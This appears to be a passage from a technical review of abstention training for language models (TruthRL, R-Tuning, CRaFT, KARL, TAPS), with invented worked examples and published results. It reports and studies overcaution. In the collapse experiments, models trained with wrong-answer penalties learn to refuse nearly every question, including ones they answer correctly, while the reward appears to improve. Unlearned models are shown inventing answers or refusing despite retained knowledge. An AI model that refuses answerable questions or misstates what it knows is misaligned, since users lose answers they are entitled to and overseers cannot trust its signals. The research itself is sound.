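| Llama3.1-8B | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the arithmetic. The model gave more right answers, but its answers were no more reliable than before. TruthRL removed more than 60% of the wrong answers but also reduced right answers by 1 to 4 points. R-Tuning made Llama abstain almost as often as TruthRL did, but the remaining answers were no more reliable than the untuned model's.

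TruthRL also transferred better to mathematics. On GSM8K, the R-tuned model abstained on 91% of the problems, although the untuned model solved 83% of them. The TruthRL model abstained on 3% and solved 85%.

TruthRL's abstention threshold transferred less well to MuSiQue's multi-fact questions. Without documents, the Llama version answered 8.2% of these questions correctly and 16.0% wrongly. Abstaining on all of them would have earned a higher score under TruthRL's own scoring.

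As expected, the model abstained more often when the reward for abstaining was higher. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and with these rewards the Llama model abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of CRAG questions when given documents. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who attributed most of TruthRL's advantage to better answers after a comparison at matched coverage, found that TruthRL's coverage barely changed when they retrained it with different abstention rewards. Developers therefore can't rely on the reward to produce a particular abstention rate.

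Wei and colleagues also tried giving a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This slightly lowered the average score. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge boundary moves during training.

TruthRL helped larger models less. When the models were given documents, their scores on CRAG (right answers minus wrong ones) rose by 32 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 11 for Qwen2.5 32B and 8.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. The larger models scored much higher before tuning, so they had less room to improve.

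The reward also depends on how the answers are checked. When the researchers replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule-based checker, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and answered almost none correctly. If a model is right 80% of the time but a strict checker accepts only half of its right answers, only 40% of its answers are rewarded as correct, and abstaining yields a higher reward on average.

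### Collapse into constant abstention

A model can also collapse when the checker works properly. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analysed how a penalty for wrong answers can make a model abstain on everything, including questions it answers well. Their result depends on three main conditions:

- Answering every training question would lose points on average.
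- The decision to answer depends on settings shared by all questions, so a change made for one question affects the others.
- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns −k, and abstaining earns 0. Suppose also that a model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 20% of the time on the hard half. With k = 1, answering earns an average of 0.8 on easy questions and −0.6 on hard ones, or 0.1 overall. With k = 3, the averages are 0.6 and −2.2, or −0.8 overall. The best policy for k = 3 is to answer only the easy questions. But if training first changes how often the model answers in general, the large penalties on hard questions make it abstain more on easy ones too. It then rarely gets the rewards that would reinforce answering easy questions.

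Many developers add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour, but this may not prevent the collapse. Let a be the probability of answering a question, v the log-odds of answering, v₀ their starting value, q the chance of being right and β the strength of the KL penalty. If each question had its own setting, training would change v in proportion to:

a(1 − a) × [(1 + k)q − k − β(v − v₀)]

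The first two terms in the square brackets come from the reward, and the last comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the original. All three are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 tries, so the reward and the penalty then have little effect. The answer rate on easy questions would still recover if they had separate settings from hard ones, but with shared settings, training on the hard questions lowers it too.

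The KL penalty also does little to discourage constant abstention. If the model in the example initially answers 88% of all questions, it loses about 0.70 points per question with k = 3. Constant abstention removes that loss and incurs a KL penalty of β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points when β is 0.01, a typical value.

During the collapse, the average reward rises towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly. A developer watching only the reward would see steady improvement, so developers also need to track the share of questions answered.

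GRPO can add another problem because its standard form divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight replies abstain and the eighth is wrong, the wrong answer gets a value of −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty k is 1 or 3. Once answers become rare, the model therefore trains as if k were 1, and the threshold moves to 50% whatever penalty the developer chose.

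Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B with questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They followed 500 test questions that the model answered correctly about 95% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs, and it was still near zero at step 8,000. The model could still produce the right answers, since its forced accuracy stayed at 94% to 97%. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that losses on hard questions caused the abstention on easy ones.

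A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed by step 10. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. The median reached 1.0 again, but the average reached only 0.65.

In these experiments, the researchers deliberately set up the conditions for collapse. They chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and they restricted the first token of each reply to two choices, answer or abstain. They did not test a model that was free to phrase its own abstentions. The proof does not cover ordinary language models, in which answers and abstentions share the same weights, although the experiments used such models.

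### When a penalty does not cause collapse

TruthRL shows that a penalty can work, and Che and colleagues suggest that its training data probably did not meet their first condition for collapse. The results partly support this. With documents, both untuned models scored above zero on CRAG, so answering gained points on average. Without documents, they scored −17 and −4, yet after TruthRL they still answered 34% and 55% of the questions. Losing points on average at the start may therefore be necessary for collapse, but it is not sufficient.

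Accuracy can rise during training, so a penalty that favors abstaining at the start may not keep doing so. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with different penalties for wrong answers. At the start, the model solved 70.1% of the training problems it answered, so a penalty above about 2.3 made abstaining the better choice on average. By their figures, the model nevertheless kept answering in a run with a penalty of about 3. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of problems.

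They describe this as a race between improving accuracy and spreading abstention. They tested this on logic tasks with the same reward structure, using a control that gave rewards at random at the model's starting success rate, so improvement did not increase reward. Below the threshold, all nine control runs collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with a real checker did not.

Their results suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it only when the model's accuracy has passed the new threshold. This worked on their logic tasks, but they did not try it on abstention. The method also protects only against constant abstention, so someone still has to check that the model declines the right questions.

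Collapse has also appeared in search agents. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing led an agent to refuse 99.9% of questions when reinforcement learning began without a preparatory stage. If wrong answers received no reward, refusing would have a higher expected reward than answering only when the chance of success was below 5%, which is plausible for an agent that has not yet learned to search.

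### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on correctness. The model can't earn reward by abstaining, because it always has to answer. After training, the developer withholds answers with confidence below a threshold.

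The weight α has to be greater than 1. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 gets an average reward of 0.79, while a model that always answers wrongly and reports a confidence of 0 gets 1. With α = 2, the value the researchers used, the first model gets 1.39 and the second still gets 1.

In the 1.5B model, this training raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The single 7B run ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The researchers read the confidence from the model's activations with a linear probe, so they have not shown that a model can reliably state its confidence in words. The repair also replaces learned abstention with selective answering, so the model will answer everything if a developer releases it without the threshold.

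*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for separate selection in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Its twelve reinforcement learning runs used penalties that matched or averaged the confidence thresholds in the prompts, and none of the training choices compared gave a consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might have done better.

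A separate selector was trained to judge the original model's answers. On TriviaQA, it achieved 30.9% coverage with a 14.5% error rate among the answers given, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a filter based on the model's own confidence. On Natural Questions, which the selector had not been trained on, it beat the filter but scored lower than a system that always abstained.

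## Keeping abstention tied to what the model now knows

After training changes what a model knows, the model may keep abstaining on questions about a fact it has learned, as in the customer-records example, or keep answering questions about a fact it has lost. The second mismatch usually does more harm, because the user gets a wrong answer with no warning.

The first mismatch can appear even without a later update, because refusal-aware tuning itself changes what a model can answer.

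### How CRaFT handles outdated labels

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes CRaFT to deal with this problem and traces over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. In a static conflict, two questions produce nearly identical activations, but one is labeled with an answer and the other with "I don't know". In a dynamic conflict, the model becomes able to answer a question during tuning, but the question is still labeled "I don't know".

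CRaFT tries to predict these changes before the real training begins:

1. Measure the original model's correctness and certainty on each question. For open questions, correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, and certainty is how similar the ten answers are. For multiple choice, correctness is the probability the model gives to the right option, and certainty is high when one option gets most of the probability.
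2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that the original answers correctly. The paper calls this rehearsal training. These questions contain almost no new facts, so the copy shows how tuning alone shifts the model's knowledge.
3. Measure correctness again on the copy.
4. Keep the answer to every question whose original correctness reached a threshold. Use "I don't know" only for questions that started below the threshold and became worse. Drop the rest.
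5. Keep the most certain of the questions with answers and the least certain of those with "I don't know", then train the original model on them.

These invented cases show the fourth step at a threshold of 0.5:

| Correctness before | Correctness after rehearsal | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | Keep the answer |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | Keep the answer |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Drop |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Drop |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | "I don't know" |

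The second case shows that the rule avoids teaching the model to abstain on facts it is learning, but still trains it to answer when its knowledge is fading. The fifth step also tends to exclude confident errors. Qwen3-4B repeatedly gives the same wrong answer (27%) to the dark matter question with full certainty, so the question would rarely be among the least certain.

The paper's main evidence for dynamic conflict comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU. Of 5,175 questions with an initial correctness below 0.5, 3,571 (69%) improved after rehearsal. A question can count as improved while the model still answers it wrongly, for example when the right option's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15. If the model had come to know all 3,571, its accuracy on the full set would have risen by about 25 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU questions raised the same model's accuracy by less than 3 points,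 from 66.8% to 69.5%.

Some of the improvement may come from probabilities becoming less extreme rather than from learning, since only 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or above improved. On TriviaQA, where correctness depends on sampled answers, rehearsal with 1,000 examples improved just 12% of the weak questions, and rehearsal with 8,000 improved 23%.

CRaFT made Llama-3-8B-Instruct more reliable on MMLU than training on labels based on correctness alone, but it also made the model abstain more. Wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 9.6% and right answers from 63.9% to 53.3%, so abstention rose from about 15% to 37%. The changes were much smaller on TriviaQA, where wrong answers fell from 13.2% to 10.9% and right answers from 45.4% to 43.5%. For Llama-2-7B on MMLU, a version without the rehearsal filter did slightly better than full CRaFT on the paper's own summary score.

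CRaFT also makes its prediction only once. If a developer later trains the model on new records, the labels become outdated again.

### A test with four groups

A developer can check for both mismatches by sorting questions according to what the model knew before and after an update. This table gives invented abstention rates for two models, with 100 questions in each group:

| Group | Right response now | Model that follows its knowledge | Model that repeats its old labels |
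|---|---|---|---|
| Known throughout | Answer | 5% | 5% |
| Known, then forgotten | Abstain | 80% | 10% |
| Unknown, then learned | Answer | 10% | 80% |
| Unknown throughout | Abstain | 85% | 85% |
| All 400 questions | | 45% | 45% |

Both models abstain on 45% of the questions overall, and they differ only on the middle groups. If each model answers correctly whenever it knows the fact, the first gives 185 right answers and 35 wrong ones, while the second gives 115 right and 105 wrong. Most of this difference might not show up on an ordinary test set, because an update may change the model's knowledge of only a few questions in the set.

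The test takes four steps:

1. Before the update, require several answers to each question. Keep the questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, since a single lucky guess could otherwise look like forgotten knowledge.
2. Repeat this after the update, again keeping only the consistent results.
3. Choose 100 questions for each group, matched as closely as possible in subject and wording.
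4. Ask the updated model these questions again with permission to abstain, using wording that did not appear in its training data.

The forgotten group is usually the hardest to fill. Kaplan and colleagues observed a loss of about 15 facts in 100, and at that rate a developer would need nearly 700 known questions to find 100 forgotten ones.

The group that is unknown both before and after the update should include records of the same kind as the new ones that were left out of the update. Otherwise, a model could pass by answering anything that looks like a customer record.

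A simple score is the abstention rate for forgotten facts minus the rate for learned ones. It is +70 points for the first model and −70 for the second, with a 95% margin of about 10 points. A model that abstains at random scores about 0.

### The closest existing evidence

No published experiment appears to run this test on a refusal-tuned model. For the forgotten group, the closest evidence comes from research on unlearning, which deliberately removes knowledge from a model. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested nine unlearning methods on hazardous biology questions and found that none reliably led models to admit what they had forgotten.

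The methods failed in different ways. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on the material it is meant to forget. After RMU, a model invented a description of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. NPO, which pushes the model away from its old answers, produced strings of repeated symbols. Abstention rates were low with both kinds of method, even when the prompt strongly reminded the model that it could decline.

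A third method trained the model to say "I don't know" about the material it was meant to forget. The model abstained often but still scored well above chance on multiple-choice questions about the same subject. It had therefore kept much of the knowledge, so some of its abstentions were over-refusals. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes the same two outcomes, invented answers and refusals despite retained knowledge, in models that also process images.

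Gu and colleagues also checked whether models chose an "I don't know" option because of its meaning. They replaced its text with "I like the weather in California" without moving it, and some unlearned models chose it about as often as before. When they shuffled the options, the rate at which those models chose it fell towards chance, so the earlier abstentions had depended on position.

These results contradict the assumption in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) that a well-trained model will refuse to answer once it has lost a fact. But unlearning methods distort a model in ways that ordinary forgetting may not, and none of these experiments started from a model with refusal-aware tuning.

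Knowledge editing changes specific facts in a trained model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, applied 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then asked about facts the edits had not touched. The test measured whether the model preferred its own remembered answer or one from a supplied passage. A carefully tuned LoRA version left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but the study found that editing raised the error rate among the most confident quarter of decisions from 21.7% to 34.2%. An update can therefore make confidence less reliable even where the underlying knowledge seems intact.

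An updated fact can also be hard to place in one group. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on a changed fact could give the new answer while judging both the old and new answers correct. Testers should therefore sort questions by the answers the model gives and separately record which answers it accepts.

Shen and colleagues' experiments with SEAT provide evidence on three of the four groups, but not on forgotten facts. The evidence comes only from models that had not gone through refusal-aware tuning first.

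SEAT's near-perfect score for recalling new facts measures word overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers, on the same questions used in training. It shows that the model did not decline those questions, but not that it would answer reworded ones. The model also had not previously learned to say "I don't know" to those questions, so the experiment does not show whether new knowledge can override an old abstention label.

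### Confidence or surface features

If abstention depends on a model's internal confidence, it may adjust by itself when the model's knowledge changes. If it depends on features of the question, such as its topic or phrasing, the model will keep abstaining after it learns the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared these explanations in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models abstained because a prompt allowed it, not because of refusal-aware tuning.

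The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice. Each model first had to pick one of four answers, and the researchers used the probability of its choice to measure its confidence. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time.

Four things could have predicted these abstentions: GPT-4o's earlier confidence, the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and the question's wording and topic. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor. At a confidence of 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

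This supports the confidence explanation, but the test of surface features was fairly weak. The researchers represented each question by 10 numbers that captured 23% of the variation in a standard text encoding, so some relevant features may have been missing. Confidence alone also left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The abstentions were not well targeted either. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it chose to answer.

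To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers changed Gemma's activations directly. They averaged its activations separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction for confidence. On new questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without any change, 7.0% when they added this direction, and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

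The experiment shows that this direction controls abstention, but it may not represent confidence alone. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option, so the direction partly represents a preference for answering over abstaining.

The same problem affects their estimate that changes in confidence explain 67% of the effect. Their measure of changed confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, and the model chooses whichever option has the highest probability, so the measure is nearly the same as the choice it is supposed to explain.

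Finally, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated level, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o's earlier confidence and the stated level had similar effects on its decisions. But GPT-4o did not follow the instruction exactly. When its confidence was 80% and the stated level was 46%, it should have answered, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers reworded the prompt.

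The study makes it plausible that abstention could track changes in a model's knowledge, but it did not change what any model knew. Refusal-aware tuning could also teach a more superficial rule. In preliminary experiments, Gu and colleagues found that training a model to say "I don't know" about forgotten material mostly linked the phrase to particular wordings, and the model often failed to abstain when they reworded the question.

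Even a model that abstains exactly when its confidence is low will give wrong answers when its confidence is misplaced. If learning about Bergadena makes it confident that Milan is in Greece, it will say so instead of abstaining.

### Relabelling at each checkpoint

The most direct remedy is to repeat the original labelling after every update and tune the model again. This corrects both kinds of mismatch in the training data, but it takes a lot of computation. With ten answers to each of TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions, each checkpoint requires generating and grading about 876,000 answers, then retraining the model.

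The developer must make the model answer every question during relabelling. Otherwise, the model may abstain on a fact it has learned, and the developer will again label that fact unknown.

Frequent relabelling may also bring little benefit. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tested it while training models to predict their own behaviour. Refreshing 100 or 1,000 labels every 30 to 125 training steps added 25% to 60% to the running time without improving the results. The models' answers changed too little over about 250 steps for new labels to matter. That task did not involve abstention, but the result suggests relabelling after a substantial update rather than at short intervals.

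Relabelling can't fully solve the dynamic conflict that CRaFT addresses, because the new round of tuning may change the model's knowledge again.

### Scoring the model's current outputs

Reinforcement learning can use the answers a model gives during training to estimate what it knows. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) sample a group of replies to each question. If at least one is correct, they treat the question as known and give +1 to correct answers and −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. If none is correct, they give +1 to abstentions and −1 to wrong answers.

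In the first of two training stages, some questions use a reward that gives credit only for correct answers and 0 for everything else, which encourages the model to try answering. In the second, all questions use the new reward, so the model learns to abstain on questions it still gets wrong.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All training used Natural Questions (NQ), and BioASQ contains biomedical questions. The last column for each set is calculated from the paper's figures.

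| Method | NQ: right | NQ: wrong | NQ: wrong, of answers given | BioASQ: right | BioASQ: wrong | BioASQ: wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 59% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 44% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 43% | 27.9% | 6.5% | 19% |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 25% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 9% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 28% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 14% |

KARL clearly did better than R-Tuning on both sets. It answered more questions than TruthRL but had a higher error rate, so these figures do not show which of the two would be better at the same coverage.

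The reward also sets a low threshold for answering. Suppose the model samples eight replies to a question and has a probability p of being right whenever it answers. If the other seven replies all attempt an answer, the average rewards for the eighth reply are:

answer: 2p − 1

abstain: 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1

Answering gets a higher reward than abstaining when p exceeds (1 − p)⁷, which is true when p is above about 20%. The reward can therefore favour answering questions that the model usually gets wrong.

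KARL may also fail to correct old abstentions, because it can detect that the model has learned a fact only if the model sometimes tries to answer. If the model knows the fact but abstains in all eight replies, none is correct, so KARL treats the fact as unknown. All eight replies then earn the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. The first stage has the same limitation.

It also needs a reference answer for every training question, and Gao and colleagues did not separately test learned and forgotten facts.

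### Keeping the decision outside the model

The third remedy is to train the model only to answer, then use a separate confidence score to decide which answers to withhold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this approach TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select".

In the first stage, reinforcement learning gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The prompt does not offer "I don't know" as an option. In the second stage, a confidence score ranks the answers, and the developer chooses a threshold.

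A probe got the best score overall. The researchers had the trained model answer its training questions, graded the answers, and fitted the probe to predict whether each answer was correct, using the final-layer activations at the end of the response.

The study compared TAPS with three forms of abstention training: R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO. UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. The experiments covered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. For each pairing of model and question set, all the methods started from the same model and used the same training questions.

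These are the average risks over the nine pairings, at the coverage of each competing method:

| Competing method | Its risk | Probe on the original model | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
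| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

The advantage over R-Tuning and UCPO is large. Even a probe on the original model, which had no accuracy training, had a lower average risk than either method.

The advantage over TruthRL is much less certain. TAPS with a probe won 17 of 27 comparisons, but these were not independent because they used three versions of TruthRL on the same nine pairings. The average gain also came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS's risk was 5 points lower than TruthRL's. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher on average.

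TAPS is still more practical in one respect, because a developer can change its coverage without retraining. The researchers found that raising TruthRL's abstention reward from −1 to −0.9 caused a sudden drop in coverage, while further increases had little consistent effect.

### Why the refitted probe held up

Accuracy training improved the models' answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in all nine pairings. But it often weakened confidence scores that came directly from the models, such as token probabilities, their own true-or-false judgements, and agreement among their sampled answers. The losses were largest for Llama on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

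The probe's AUROC changed much less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to fitting a new probe after training. The new probe was trained on the trained model's activations and new grades of its answers, so its inputs and labels were both up to date. The other scores were not refitted to correct for changes in how the model expressed confidence.

However, the researchers did not test the original probe on the trained model, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from refitting and how much came from using graded answers at all. Shi and colleagues found that old probes still separated answerable from unanswerable questions after HotpotQA tuning, so refitting may not always be necessary.

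Better answers could also make up for weaker confidence scores. Accuracy training lowered the average risk over all coverage levels in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score. In many of those 28, the score had become worse at separating right from wrong answers.

A probe takes little compute to run, but fitting it requires graded answers, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues drew from training sets of 5,000 or 10,000 questions. Semantic entropy needs no graded answers, but it requires ten extra responses to every question a user asks. The accuracy training used eight GPUs, four to train the model and four to run the judge.

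The experiments covered only short factual answers from models of up to 8 billion parameters, without retrieved documents. The researchers also trained and tested within one question set at a time. The results therefore do not show whether a probe fitted on trivia would work for customer records.

### Choosing among the remedies

No study has compared these remedies on facts that a model has learned or forgotten since its abstention training, so the middle columns below are predictions based on how each method works.

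| Remedy | Facts learned since | Facts lost since | Needed after each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling and retraining | Should answer, if relabelling required an answer | Should abstain | Several graded answers per question and a new tuning run |
| Scoring current outputs | Should answer, if the model still tries during training | Should abstain once sampled answers fail | A reinforcement learning run with reference answers |
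| Deciding outside the model | Can answer, because the model always offers an answer | Can withhold, if the confidence score detects the error | Graded answers to refit the probe and reset the threshold |

For a model that changes often, keeping the abstention decision outside the model is probably best, because refitting a probe takes far less compute than retraining the model. The graded answers used to refit the probe should cover both new facts and older ones that the model may now get wrong because of the update. Otherwise, the probe may learn nothing about the errors the update introduced.

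A probe added to a model that already abstains can withhold more answers, but it cannot recover those the model declined to give. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this combination with a TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B. On two of the three question sets, the combination sometimes had lower risk than TAPS when both answered few questions. To recover newly learned facts from such a model, a developer must first get it to answer, either with a prompt that requires an answer or with further training.
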